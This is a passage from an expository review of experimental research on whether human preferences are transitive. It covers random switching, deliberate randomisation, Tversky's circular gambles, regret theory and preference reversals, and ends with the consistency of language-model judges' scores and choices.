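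A rate of circular choices is much easier to interpret when we also know the switching rate, which is how often choices change when a comparison is repeated. Students in the motives study made circular choices in 5% of triads, and a switching rate of 10% would be enough to account for that. Error alone could also explain GPT-4o's 4.7% rate of circular judgements if the model switched on about 9% of repeated comparisons, but if it switched on only 2%, most of those circular judgements would need another explanation.

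This works even if people have different error rates. Each person's rate of circles is half their own switching rate, so the average rate of circles is half the average switching rate. But it requires each person to be equally error-prone on all three pairs. The table shows what happens when that is false but the average switching rate stays at about 20%.

| Error rate on each neighbouring pair | Error rate on coast or city | Average switching rate | Rate of circles |
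|---|---|---|---|
| 11.3% | 11.3% | 20% | 10% |
| 16% | 3% | 20% | 5% |
| 5% | 30% | 20% | 27% |

The middle row is the most realistic for options that differ mainly in how good they are. Nora often confuses neighbouring options but seldom confuses her best and worst, so the rate of circles halves. The bottom row describes someone who finds the best and worst options hardest to compare, perhaps because they are so different in kind. That is probably rare, but it shows that the rate of circles can exceed 10%. A rate somewhat above half the switching rate is therefore a reason to look at the pairs separately before concluding that preferences conflict.

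Independence is harder to check. In *Conditional Independence in a Binary Choice Experiment*, Wilcox (2024) had 204 people make 100 choices between gambles. Twelve pairs appeared twice, once just after a pair in which most people would take the riskier gamble and once just after a pair in which most would take the safer one. Wilcox found no reliable sign that people's answers depended on the choice they had just made. This supports independence, but only from the choice immediately before, and none of the pairs formed a triad. Memory could also break the assumption. If people remember and repeat their earlier answers, they will switch less than their error rate implies, and the calculation will predict too few circles.

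Repeating the whole triad gives a sharper test. With an error rate of 11.3% on every pair, someone with a transitive ranking would produce the same circle twice in a row less than 1% of the time. Someone with a circular preference, such as Tversky's employer, would do so 49% of the time. A single circle is therefore weak evidence of a circular preference, but a repeated one is strong evidence.

### Varying on purpose

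So far we have treated every answer as either an expression of preference or a slip, but people might also vary their answers deliberately. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) tested this in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* by telling people that a question was about to be repeated.

In the first part of the experiment, 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, chose between two gambles at a time. The same pairs came up several times, separated by other questions, and the students were not warned that they would repeat. In a later part, they answered seven of the same questions three times in a row, and were told in the instructions that they would. A typical hard question offered a choice between a gamble with an even chance of paying $0.50 or $4.50 and one that paid between $1.60 and $2.80. One randomly chosen round determined the payment for both parts.

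When the repeats were spread out, 90% of the students varied their answer to at least one question, compared with 71% when the repeats were in a row. Almost all of the variation was on hard questions, where neither gamble was clearly better. When the researchers asked why, 79% of those who had varied their answers to repeats in a row said they had done it on purpose, mostly to hedge or diversify.

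Since only one round counted, a student who picked the first gamble once and the second twice was in effect choosing a one-in-three chance of playing the first and a two-in-three chance of playing the second. Expected utility theory gives no reason to do this, because the value of a mixture is an average of the values of its parts and cannot exceed the better one. But suppose a student is unsure how cautious to be. The first gamble is worth $2 to her by a cautious standard and $4 by a bolder one, while the second is worth $4 and $2. If she judges each option by the lower of its two values, each gamble is worth $2, but an even mixture is worth about $3 by either standard, so she prefers to mix. Agranov and Ortoleva favour a model of this kind.

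No single ranking of the two gambles could produce such a student's answers, so they count as inconsistent. She could still have a stable ranking of the possible mixtures of the two. Whether her preferences conflict depends on whether the researcher treats the gambles or the mixtures as the options.

Mistakes seem unlikely to explain why 71% of students changed their answer to a question they had answered seconds earlier. Students typically spent seven seconds on a hard question the first time and two seconds on each repeat, which suggests that they were following a plan, although they may just have become familiar with the gambles. But Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their test assumes a person's utility stays fixed between repeats. If it fluctuates even over a few seconds, random utility can also explain the results. Students may also have invented their reasons when they were later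 asked to explain their choices.

The same behaviour appears with larger gambles and other kinds of choice. In three shorter experiments, people again answered the same question three times in a row, with advance warning. Half of 26 students varied their answers when the gamble's stakes were ten times higher. So did 34% of 47 students choosing between payments now and later, and 42% of 57 students dividing money among three people.

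In *Stable Randomization*, Agranov, Healy and Nielsen tested whether people who vary their answers in one setting also do so in others. They showed 84 students each question 20 times on a single screen, using two kinds of gamble and two kinds of game. About half (52%) mixed their answers in all four settings, and 17% did so in none. Nearly 70% mixed at least once when one option was plainly better, which is more than one would expect if mixing were just noise on close questions.

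In one of these questions, an experimenter drew one of 20 numbered balls. The better bet paid $25 on balls 1 to 15, the worse bet paid $25 on balls 16 to 20, and both paid $5 otherwise. Someone who put 15 of their 20 choices on the better bet and five on the worse one would earn $17.50 on average, instead of $20 for always choosing the better bet. Some of this mixing was probably a mistake. When other students made their choices one at a time, and learned after each whether it was the one that counted, the share who mixed on these questions fell by more than 20 percentage points to about 40%. It stayed there when those students went back to answering all 20 at once. The share did not fall like this when students chose between a risky bet and a sure sum, where mixing costs little or nothing.

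### Does deliberate mixing explain ordinary switching?

Researchers usually space out repeated questions without announcing them, so people in those studies who change their answers are not necessarily doing so on purpose. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues argue that most ordinary switching comes from noise, which has more effect when the options are close in value.

They begin with the data of Agranov and Ortoleva, who had reported that small differences in value did not account for the variation, because the distinction between hard and easy questions predicted it much better. But the hard pairs differed by at most 7.25 tokens in expected value and the easy pairs by at least 15, so "hard" largely meant that the options were close in value. The headline figure of 90% also makes the students seem more erratic than they were. They gave the same answer all three times in more than 78% of cases, which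 implies a switching rate below 15%.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues gave 103 students in Zurich 37 pairs of gambles, including 30 new pairs, and repeated each pair four times, never consecutively. Students varied their answers on about 50% of the hard pairs, 16% of the new pairs and 1.5% of the easy pairs. Across all the pairs, they were less consistent when they valued the two gambles more similarly.

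The same students then chose how they would like to mix each pair of gambles. They picked an urn holding four balls, each standing for one of the gambles, so an urn with three balls for the first gamble matched choosing it three times out of four. Students picked a mixed urn in 945 cases, and the urn matched their earlier answers in only 15% of them. If they had drawn from their preferred urn before each answer, about 40% of cases should have matched. The expected rate is not higher because random draws often miss the exact mix. An evenly mixed urn, for example, would split four answers evenly only 37.5% of the time. In 61% of the 945 cases, the student had given the same answer all four times.

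This makes it unlikely that people were carrying out their preferred mixture when they switched in the first part. Some of the switching may still have been deliberate, since a person could hedge roughly, or want to mix on one occasion and not another. In a later online experiment with 221 people, 31 said they had noticed the repeats and had not tried to be consistent. Ten of those 31 mentioned hedging or something like it, and 12 said they had changed their minds. People in that experiment chose a coin flip 12% of the time when it was free and 4.5% of the time when it cost money. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that some people like to randomise when an experiment makes the option obvious, but they deny that this explains most inconsistency.

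Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, tried to settle the matter by recording how people moved the mouse. They repeated Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment with 49 students. When the repeats were spread out, 84% of the students varied their answers at least once, compared with 65% when the repeats came in a row. A mouse path that bends towards one option before ending at the other suggests that the person was drawn to both. When the repeats came in a row, the paths were much straighter after the first answer, as one would expect if students had planned all three answers at the start. When the repeats were spread out, the paths stayed about as curved as they were for the first answer.

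Adamo and Coricelli also interpret varied answers to spread-out repeats as deliberate, mainly because most students' paths were no more curved when they switched than when they did not. The lack of a difference in a small group is weak evidence for that. If the same wish to mix lay behind both kinds of variation, students who varied their answers to a hard question when the repeats were spread out should have been more likely to vary them when the repeats came in a row, but they were not reliably so. When the researchers fitted two simplified models to the choices, the one with random error did better than the one with deliberate mixing, but not decisively.

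For now, noise around close preferences better explains switching on unannounced repeats, while much of the switching on announced repeats looks deliberate. If the answers are independent, we can calculate circles from switching in either case, because the calculation depends only on how often people give their less common answer, not on why. But when people mix their answers on purpose, *e* is no longer the probability of a mistake.

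## How often people's preferences run in a circle

Someone's three choices may form a circle only because they made a mistake or changed their mind between questions. To show that the preferences themselves are circular, an experimenter needs a reason to expect one particular circle and enough repeated choices to rule out noise. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce such circles.

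### Tversky's five gambles

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each step down the table lowers the prize by 25 cents and raises the chance of winning by about four percentage points. Tversky showed students the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc, so they had to judge it by eye. He expected some of them to ignore small differences in chance and choose between neighbouring gambles by the prize, taking a over b, b over c, and so on. The difference in chance between a and e is too large to miss, so he expected the same students to take e over a. The employer with three job candidates follows the same rule, but ignores small differences in intelligence rather than chance.

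Tversky first tested 18 Harvard undergraduates on the four neighbouring pairs of gambles and on the pair a and e, three times each. He kept the eight who usually took the higher prize in at least three of the neighbouring pairs and usually chose e over a. They came back weekly for five weeks and, over that time, chose 20 times between the gambles in each of the ten possible pairs. Tversky mixed in other gambles to make earlier answers harder to remember.

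Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the expected direction. One chose gamble a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60%, and e over a 85%. Another explained afterwards that he chose the larger prize when two gambles were similar and the better chance of winning when they were very different. When asked whether this might make his choices intransitive, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

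Tversky was asking whether an experimenter could produce reliable circles, and he picked the students most likely to make them, so these results don't show how common circles are, and he did not claim that they did. The exact chances and prizes also mattered. When he gave the screening questions to another 36 students, 13 met his criterion with the original gambles, but only six did when the chances were further apart and eight when the prizes were closer together. If the students had chosen by coin flip, five or six of the 36 would have passed, so only the original gambles gave a pass rate clearly above chance. A student could also pass without choosing in a circle, because the criterion allowed one of the four small steps to go the other way.

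### Circles without circular preferences

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), argue that these data, and most data like them, do not show circular preferences. Like Nora with her urn, someone can violate weak stochastic transitivity by switching between transitive rankings. Their example is an adviser who meets a student in whichever of two places is nearer to where the adviser is teaching that day. On any one day, her ranking of three meeting places by distance is transitive. But she teaches in three buildings, so her usual choices across days run in a circle: she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

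A circle rules out changing rankings only if the probabilities of its three steps add up to less than 1 or more than 2. For Tversky's student who chose a over c, c over e and e over a, the total is 0.70 + 0.60 + 0.85 = 2.15. But each of those figures comes from only 20 choices, and Regenwetter and colleagues found that departures as small as this student's could easily arise by chance. Six of the eight students had at least one total outside the range of 1 to 2, but only one student's departure was statistically significant.

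The student who described his rule passed this test, but his account is some evidence that he reasoned in a way that produces circular preferences. Passing the test therefore does not prove that a person had a ranking in mind each time they chose.

Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students in Illinois. They used three sets of gambles: an updated version of Tversky's, one in which every gamble was worth $8.80 on average, and one with gift certificates for things like sandwiches and film rentals as prizes. Each student chose from every pair 20 times. One student's choices broke the limits significantly in both cash sets, and no student's did in the gift certificate set. In simulations, the test caught about 77% of randomly generated choosers whose true choice probabilities lay outside the limits, so it had a good chance of detecting clear violations.

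Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reached a very different conclusion from overlapping data. They reanalysed Tversky's experiment and four replications, including the one in Illinois. A model that violates weak stochastic transitivity fitted best for two-thirds of the participants for whom their models made a prediction. They also report that earlier Bayesian analyses of these experiments found strong evidence, for about a quarter of participants, against the hypothesis that people's rankings change but are always transitive. At least two of the five experiments used only people selected for showing circular preferences, so a quarter is probably too high for people in general. Even so, the estimate clearly depends on the statistical method as well as on the choices.

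### One person in 136

Someone who follows Tversky's rule should apply it to more than one kind of choice. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs*, gave 136 students in California three sets of five gambles built from the same amounts and chances. In one set, as in Tversky's, a smaller prize came with a better chance of winning. In the other two, the lower prize varied in steps of $4, from $8 to $24. Someone who ignores a difference of $4 but not one of $16 should do so in both of those sets, so the researchers could use a student's choices in one set to predict choices in another.

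The students answered every question many times, with the two gambles swapping places on the screen. In 333 of the 408 combinations of student and set, the student's most common pattern of answers was the same for both arrangements. Only seven of those 333 patterns (2%) were circular, and they came from six people. One person had circular patterns in two sets that a single version of Tversky's rule could explain.

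That person failed a further test of the rule. Suppose one gamble pays $95 or $5, another pays $55 or $20, and both have the same chance of paying the higher amount. Someone who compares gambles one feature at a time will find no difference in chance and decide by the prizes, so they should make the same choice whether the shared chance is 95% or 10%. This person chose the riskier gamble when the chance was high and the safer one when it was low, and switched in the same way in 43 of 44 such tests. Most of the other students tended to do the same.

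The failure is evidence against Tversky's explanation of the circle, but not against the circle's existence. In each of the two sets, this person made the choice that closed the circle in 19 of 22 answers, which someone guessing on that question would almost never do. Birnbaum and Bahra estimate that the incidence of intransitive preferences in designs like theirs is below 5%.

Their data also cast doubt on the test that Regenwetter and colleagues used, which assumes that people in effect draw a new ranking for every question. Ten of the 51 students in the first experiment answered all 20 questions in one block consistently, then reversed every answer in another block. If they had drawn a new ranking for each question, the odds against such a reversal would be about a million to one. People seem to keep a ranking for a while and then change it.

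### Regret

Regret theory, which Loomes and Sugden proposed in 1982, gives a different reason to expect circular preferences. It assumes that people compare what two gambles would pay in the same circumstances and give extra weight to large differences. Suppose the payout depends on whether a ball is red, white or blue, with each colour equally likely.

| Gamble | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
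| A | £10 | £20 | £30 |
| B | £20 | £30 | £10 |
| C | £30 | £10 | £20 |

A pays £20 more than B on blue and £10 less on the other two colours. Someone who finds missing out on £20 more than twice as bad as missing out on £10 will choose A over B, and for the same reason B over C and C over A. Someone who picks whichever gamble pays more on most of the colours will have the opposite cycle, choosing B over A, C over B and A over C.

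Loomes, Starmer and Sugden tested the theory in experiments published in 1989 and 1991, and found more circles in the direction it predicts than in the opposite one. Random errors could also produce this imbalance if some questions are harder than others. For example, if everyone ranks X above Y and Y above Z, they might make errors 10% of the time on each neighbouring pair and 30% of the time on X and Z. About 24% would then choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, while fewer than 1% would choose the opposite circle.

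Sopher and Gigliotti repeated the experiments in 1993 and could explain the choices with transitive preferences and random errors. However, Regenwetter and colleagues point out that some of the error rates this required were above 25%. In *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015) measured each participant's preferences and tailored the questions to produce circles if regret theory or a similar theory was right, but they saw only a few circles.

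### Gambles built to produce circles

Butler and Pogrebna had much more success in *Predictably intransitive preferences* (2018). In one of their sets, gamble X pays £15 with a chance of 2/3 and £3 otherwise, Y pays £10 for certain, and Z pays £27 with a chance of 1/3 and £5 otherwise. X pays more than Y two times in three, Y pays more than Z two times in three, and Z pays more than X five times in nine. Anyone who always picks the gamble that will probably pay more will therefore choose in a circle.

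A hundred students at the University of Warwick answered the three questions about each of ten such sets, and answered them all again later. On average, their three answers about a set formed a circle 26.5% of the time. The rate was 59% for the set just described and 6% for a control set based on more conventional gambles.

Noise does not easily explain these rates. The students changed 32% of their answers when they were asked the same questions again. If errors were equally likely on every question, that much switching would make 16% of triads circular, and students would repeat the same circle less than 2% of the time. They repeated it almost 12% of the time. Unequal error rates cannot explain the 59% either, because even people who never erred on two of the questions and guessed on the third would choose in a circle only half the time. The 51 students who switched least also made more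 circles, averaging 6.2 out of a possible 20, compared with 4.6 for the other 49.

Butler and Pogrebna designed the gambles to produce circles, and the 59% set had already done so in a pilot, so these rates don't apply to choices in general. When they altered that set, mainly by swapping which gamble had the lowest possible payout, the rate fell from 59% to 21%. Most of the circles ran in the opposite direction from what people would produce by picking the gamble more likely to win, so that rule cannot be the main cause.

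### Sixty answers to each question

Having only two answers to each question makes it hard to tell whether many people sometimes have circular preferences or a few people always do. In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) took four of the sets that had produced the most circles and asked each student every question 60 times, twice in each of 30 short sessions. He dropped two students who seemed to be answering at random and analysed the other 22 with the true-and-error model, which estimates noise from how often a person's two answers to the same question differ within a session.

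For 20 of the 22 students, the most common pattern of preferences was transitive. But seven had circular preferences more often than error could explain, and circular patterns made up about 14% of all the estimated true preferences. Only one student had the same circular preference for almost the whole experiment. Another gave varied answers for most of it, then always chose in the same circle in all four sets during the last eight sessions.

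The usual tests would have missed that last student. Over all 30 sessions, the probabilities of the three steps added up to between 1.5 and 1.8 in every set, well within the limits that changing rankings allow. Choice rates alone do not show which answers occurred together. In an extreme case, someone could choose in one circle a third of the time, in the opposite circle another third, and by a ranking the rest, and still pass both the limits test and weak stochastic transitivity.

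The 14% applies only to these four sets, and even for them the estimate varies. When Birnbaum applied the same model to the Warwick students' answers, he estimated that about 44% of their preferences in these sets were circular. The students came from different populations, and in Birnbaum's version a single marble decided the outcome of both gambles, which made the gambles easier to compare.

### Fast choices

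*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses response times to distinguish circular choices caused by noise from those that reflect circular preferences. People take longer over close decisions and make more errors on them, so a circle caused by noise should include at least one slow choice.

A reanalysis of two earlier experiments with gambles found that participants, on average, broke weak stochastic transitivity in 21% of the possible circles in the first experiment and 15% in the second. Every choice in the circle was fast for that person in 54% of those cases in the first experiment and 90% in the second.

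Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also developed a stricter test. It counts someone as preferring x to y only if, for every possible time limit, they chose x at least as often as y among the answers they gave within that limit. If all three steps of a circle pass, noise around transitive preferences cannot explain them, provided that stronger preferences always produce faster answers. One participant passed on all three steps even though they made the weakest of the three choices only 60% of the time. The researchers conclude that a substantial share of the violations reflect genuinely circular preferences.

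The method relies on response speed reflecting strength of preference. Suppose the adviser always knows at once which meeting place is nearer and answers equally fast whichever it is. She makes each choice two-thirds of the time at every speed, so she would pass the test on all three steps and be wrongly classified as having a circular preference. The method is most convincing when people have to weigh the options, as they do with gambles.

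### Moral choices

Regenwetter and others have also tested whether moral preferences are transitive. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* compares three models of how 28 people made choices. In the weak utility model, each person has one fixed ranking and chooses the preferred option at least half the time. In the random utility model, the ranking can vary. The third model is a stricter version of the weak utility model that allows only a small amount of error.

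Everyone's choices were consistent with both the weak utility model and the random utility model, but the strict version did poorly. A statistical comparison favoured the random utility model. So these people's moral choices can be explained without circular preferences, but the choices varied too much to come from one ranking applied almost without error. This fits with how often people changed their answers about moral dilemmas and hard kidney cases.

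The strict version's failure is the more informative result. The weak utility model is easy to satisfy because it allows errors on almost half of all choices. A person can also fit the random utility model while choosing in a circle for several sessions in a row, as Birnbaum's student did.

### What each figure counts

| Study | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Regenwetter and colleagues, cash gambles | Circular triads | 11% |
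| Regenwetter and colleagues, gift certificates | Circular triads | 3% |
| Regenwetter and colleagues, all gambles | People whose choices significantly broke the limits for changing rankings | 1 of 18 |
| Birnbaum and Bahra | Most common answer patterns that were circular | 2% |
| Birnbaum and Bahra | People with linked circles in two sets | 1 of 136 |
| Butler and Pogrebna | Circular triads | 26.5% |
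| Butler and Pogrebna | Triads with the same circle both times | 12% |
| Birnbaum | Estimated true preferences that were circular | 14% |
| Birnbaum | People with circular preferences at least some of the time | 7 of 22 |

A raw count includes every circle, whatever caused it. The 11% and 3% come from adding up the counts that Regenwetter and colleagues published for each student. Noise alone would produce 10% at a typical switching rate, so a group can reach 11% even when only one person in it shows clear signs of circular preferences.

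The number of times someone chooses in a circle is also a poor guide to whether they have circular preferences. Someone who barely cares which gamble they get will make many circles in both directions without having a circular preference. One student in Illinois chose in a circle in 55 of 200 triads in one cash set, slightly more often than expected from coin flips, but changing rankings explained those choices well. The student whose choices changing rankings could not explain chose in a circle in only 29 of 200 triads in the other cash set.

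The length of the circle also matters, because longer circles are less likely to arise by chance. Birnbaum and Bahra looked for circles through all five gambles in a set, using five answers at a time. Only two of the 32 possible patterns of five answers are circular, so someone answering at random would produce one about 6% of the time, compared with 25% for triads. Circular patterns made up as much as 5% of the answers in some of their sets. That rate is much closer to chance than the 11% of circular triads in Illinois, even though it is lower.

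The raw share of a language model's triads that are circular should be compared with the same raw share for people, measured on options of the same kind and about as close in value. Comparing it with the figure of one person in 136 would make the model look far less coherent than people, mainly because that figure counts people instead of triads and leaves out circles produced by noise.

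## Choosing one option while pricing the other higher

Ordinary-looking bets are enough to produce preference reversals, in which people choose one option but put a higher price or rating on the other. These reversals are much easier to produce than stable circular preferences.

### A safe bet and a long shot

The standard experiment uses pairs of bets with similar average payouts. In one well-known pair, the safe bet has a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. The long shot has an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Each pays about $3.85 on average.

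Nora first says which of the two bets she would rather play. Later she sees each bet alone, imagines that she owns it, and states the lowest price she would sell it for. In many experiments, a random draw then produces an offer. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise she plays it. She gains nothing by misstating her price. If a bet is worth $4 to her, she asks for $6, and the offer is $5, she has to play a bet she would rather have sold.

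Suppose she chooses the safe bet but asks $3 for it and $5 for the long shot. This is a standard reversal. In a non-standard reversal, she chooses the long shot but prices the safe bet higher.

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic first reported these reversals in 1971. They had noticed that people chose between bets mostly by the chance of winning, but priced them mostly by the amount they could win. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) reports Lichtenstein and Slovic's results as shares of all decisions.

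| Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments | Standard reversals | Non-standard reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary bets, selling prices | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| Imaginary bets, highest price they would pay | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| Real bets, selling prices | 32.1% | 4.8% |

Someone who guessed at both tasks would reverse half the time, equally often in each direction. The total reversal rates here, from 37% to 46%, are not far below that, but in the selling experiments nearly all the reversals were in the same direction. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers betting their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

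Economists were sceptical of the finding. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) set out to discredit its relevance to economics but confirmed it instead. They thought people might be asking high prices out of a bargaining habit, so in one experiment they asked for the amount of money that would be exactly as good as the bet, and reversals were about as common as before.

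They also compared students who received a fixed fee with students who might play their bets for real. Braga shows that the three ways of calculating reversal rates give different impressions.

| Grether and Plott's reversals as a share of | Fixed fee: standard | Fixed fee: non-standard | Real bets: standard | Real bets: non-standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 29% | 6% | 26% | 8% |
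| Choices of the same bet | 59% | 11% | 73% | 13% |
| Cases with the same bet priced higher | 39% | 22% | 32% | 46% |

Grether and Plott used the middle row and concluded that real bets made the phenomenon stronger. But students making real bets chose the safe bet less often (36% of the time, against 49%), so the same number of standard reversals would have been a larger share of those choices. As a share of all decisions, standard reversals fell slightly.

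The middle row can also look lopsided when the two types of reversal are equally common. Someone who chooses the safe bet 20% of the time and, independently, prices it higher 20% of the time makes standard reversals in 16% of decisions and non-standard reversals in another 16%. But she reverses 80% of her choices of the safe bet and only 20% of her choices of the long shot. Shares of all decisions are therefore a better guide to whether one type of reversal is more common.

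As with switching, people reverse less often when the options differ more in value. In a later experiment by the economist Glenn Harrison, reversals of both kinds made up 45% of decisions with Grether and Plott's bets, 15% when the safe bet was worth 50 cents more on average than the long shot, and 10% when it was worth a dollar more.

### How lopsided can random error be?

Anyone who makes mistakes will sometimes choose one bet and price the other higher, so a high total of these reversals is weak evidence of anything beyond carelessness. Carelessness doesn't explain as easily why reversals are more common in one direction than the other.

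Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this with a simple model. Let *p* be the probability that someone truly prefers the safe bet, *r* the probability that they choose the wrong bet, and *s* the probability that they put the higher price on the wrong bet. They reverse when they make exactly one of these two errors:

P(standard) = *p*(1 − *r*)*s* + (1 − *p*)*r*(1 − *s*)

P(non-standard) = (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*s* + *pr*(1 − *s*)

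The difference between the two is (2*p* − 1)(*s* − *r*). Errors of this kind can therefore produce an imbalance only if most people prefer the same bet and one task is more error-prone than the other.

Lichtenstein and Slovic rejected the model. However, in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, Braga points out that they had tested only the case where *p* is 0.5, in which the model always predicts equal numbers of standard and non-standard reversals. Braga let all three probabilities vary. For the imaginary bets with selling prices, the model fit best when only 12% of people truly preferred the safe bet, and people chose the wrong bet 46% of the time but never made a mistake in ranking the prices. Even then, it predicts non-standard reversals in about 6% of decisions, twice the observed rate. With more than a thousand decisions, that difference is too large to be due to chance.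 Braga could also reject the model for the other two experiments.

Changing preferences can better explain why standard reversals are more common than non-standard ones. Suppose Nora has three equally likely moods. In the first, the safe bet is worth £3 to her and the long shot £2. In the second they are worth £5 and £4, and in the third £1 and £6. She prefers the safe bet in two of the three moods, so she chooses it two-thirds of the time. She prices each bet separately, and her mood may change between pricing one and pricing the other, so there are nine possible pairs of prices. The safe bet has the higher price in only three of them. If her moods when choosing and when pricing each bet are independent, she will choose the safe bet but price the long shot higher (a standard reversal) 44% of the time, and do the opposite (a non-standard reversal) 11% of the time, without ever making an error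 or having a circular preference.

However, few people would value a nearly certain payout at £1, £3 or £5 with equal probability. Braga simulated more plausible preferences, in which people's appetite for risk varied around an average. In these simulations, with the bets that most experiments used, the difference between how often people chose the safe bet and how often they priced it higher was less than 10 percentage points, unless they chose it at least three-quarters of the time. Among Grether and Plott's students playing for real money, the difference was 18 points. Braga concludes that there is no evidence so far that such random preferences explain preference reversal, but accepts that the test isn't conclusive because it depends on which preferences count as plausible.

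In an experiment by Braga and Chris Starmer, people offered each bet for sale in five successive auctions and then chose between the bets. The researchers compared these choices with the final prices. When only the person asking the lowest price sold the bet, the usual imbalance disappeared, with 16 standard and 15 non-standard reversals in 87 decisions. People still contradicted themselves 36% of the time, but random variation could explain the pattern. When everyone sold except the two people asking the most, the imbalance remained, with 30 standard and 7 non-standard reversals in 86 decisions. The total reversal rate in this group was 43%, so totals alone would have made the two groups look fairly similar.

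### Circular preferences or bad prices?

If noise doesn't explain the imbalance, Nora's preferences may be circular, so that she prefers the safe bet to the long shot, the long shot to $4, and $4 to the safe bet. Or her preferences may be transitive, but her prices may not reflect them accurately.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated these explanations by also asking people to choose between each bet and a sum of money between the prices they had given the two bets. Nora priced the safe bet at $3 and the long shot at $5, so the sum could be $4. If she takes the long shot over $4, and $4 over the safe bet, her choices form a circle. If she takes $4 over the long shot, she overpriced it at $5. If she takes the safe bet over $4, she underpriced it at $3.

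Only about 10% of the standard reversals classified in this way involved circular preferences. Nearly two-thirds came from overpricing the long shot alone, and the rest involved underpricing the safe bet. This is evidence against regret as the main cause, since regret theory explains reversals through circular preferences.

Tversky and colleagues attribute the overpricing to scale compatibility, meaning that people give more weight to the payoffs when they have to answer in money. Lichtenstein and Slovic had suggested a possible mechanism, in which people start from the prize and adjust downwards for the chance of losing, but not far enough. This hardly affects the price of the safe bet, because its $4 prize is already close to what the bet is worth. The long shot's $16 prize is far above what that bet is worth, so adjusting too little leaves the price much too high.

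If so, people should reverse less when they don't answer in money. Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, gave people a sum of money and asked what chance of winning a prize would make them swap it for the bet. These answers contradicted people's choices less often than their prices did, and a model of random choice could account for the remaining reversals. This is compatible with Braga's result. Random variation does not explain the classic pattern by itself, but it may do so together with a bias from answering in money.

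However, Collins and James found that people who made more errors within a task could show fewer reversals between tasks, so fewer reversals did not mean better decisions. For example, someone who looked only at the chance of winning and ignored the prizes would never reverse on these bets, because she would make the same mistake in both tasks.

Researchers still dispute how many preference reversals come from circular preferences and how many from pricing errors. *The causes of preference reversal* also reported reversals between payments at different dates, where people choose one future payment but say that another is worth more cash today. *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals* (2022) found similar levels of these reversals even after adjusting for how variable and imprecise people's answers were. But it disputes the earlier paper's explanation for most of them,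 and reports substantial intransitivity in the choices as well as overvaluation of both options. A reversal rate alone therefore can't show how common circular preferences or pricing errors are.

### Lives instead of dollars

People's preferences also change with the format of the question when lives are at stake. Braga describes a 1988 study in which Israelis considered two road safety programmes. About 600 people a year were dying in traffic accidents. One programme would reduce this to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and the other to 570 at $12 million. When asked to choose, 67% took the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one of the costs missing, and filled in the figure that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. For example, someone who finds the two equally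 attractive when that programme costs $40 million should prefer the cheaper one when it costs $55 million. If the groups were comparable, at least 63% of people would have given contradictory answers in the two formats.

*Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) tests for the same kind of reversal in moral dilemmas. Its six studies, with 719 participants in total, compared killing one person directly to save many with killing one person indirectly, through some intervening mechanism, to save a few. People rated the direct killing as worse when they judged each action on its own, but as better when they judged the two side by side. They also judged the direct killing to be the better action more often in a matching task, like filling in the missing cost above, than when they chose between the actions or rated them.

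Several of these studies compared different groups, but Landy and colleagues also found all three effects when the same people did both tasks. The differences between matching and the other tasks were larger among people with more faith in their intuition. The researchers think the results support the view that people at least sometimes construct moral judgments on the spot. If so, it would be a mistake to treat either a person's moral ratings or their choices as the true record of their values and the other as a noisy copy.

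### Scores and choices in language models

Researchers often ask language models to judge the quality of answers, either by scoring each answer separately or by picking the better of two. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both kinds of judgment from people and from GPT-3.5. The preference implied by the scores differed from the direct choice in 58% of comparisons for people and 59.4% for the model.

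These rates look far worse than those for bets, but they include ties. Scoring two answers equally and then preferring one counts as a disagreement, as does scoring them differently and then calling them equal. With three equally common verdicts, unrelated scores and choices would disagree 67% of the time, compared with 50% for two. The human figure may also include disagreement between people, since Bansal and colleagues collected the scores and choices independently, and one annotator's choices agreed with the majority of three others only about 63% of the time.

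*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) also counted ties as conflicts and found a conflict rate of 28% for GPT-4o when the model scored answers out of five. The rate fell to 24% when it scored them out of 100, which leaves more room to separate two good answers. Harrison, who did not count ties as reversals, had found the opposite with bets. Fewer people reversed when they had to price in steps of a dollar or two, because a coarse scale produces more ties. A coarse scale can therefore make the same chooser look more or less consistent, depending on whether the researcher counts ties as inconsistent.

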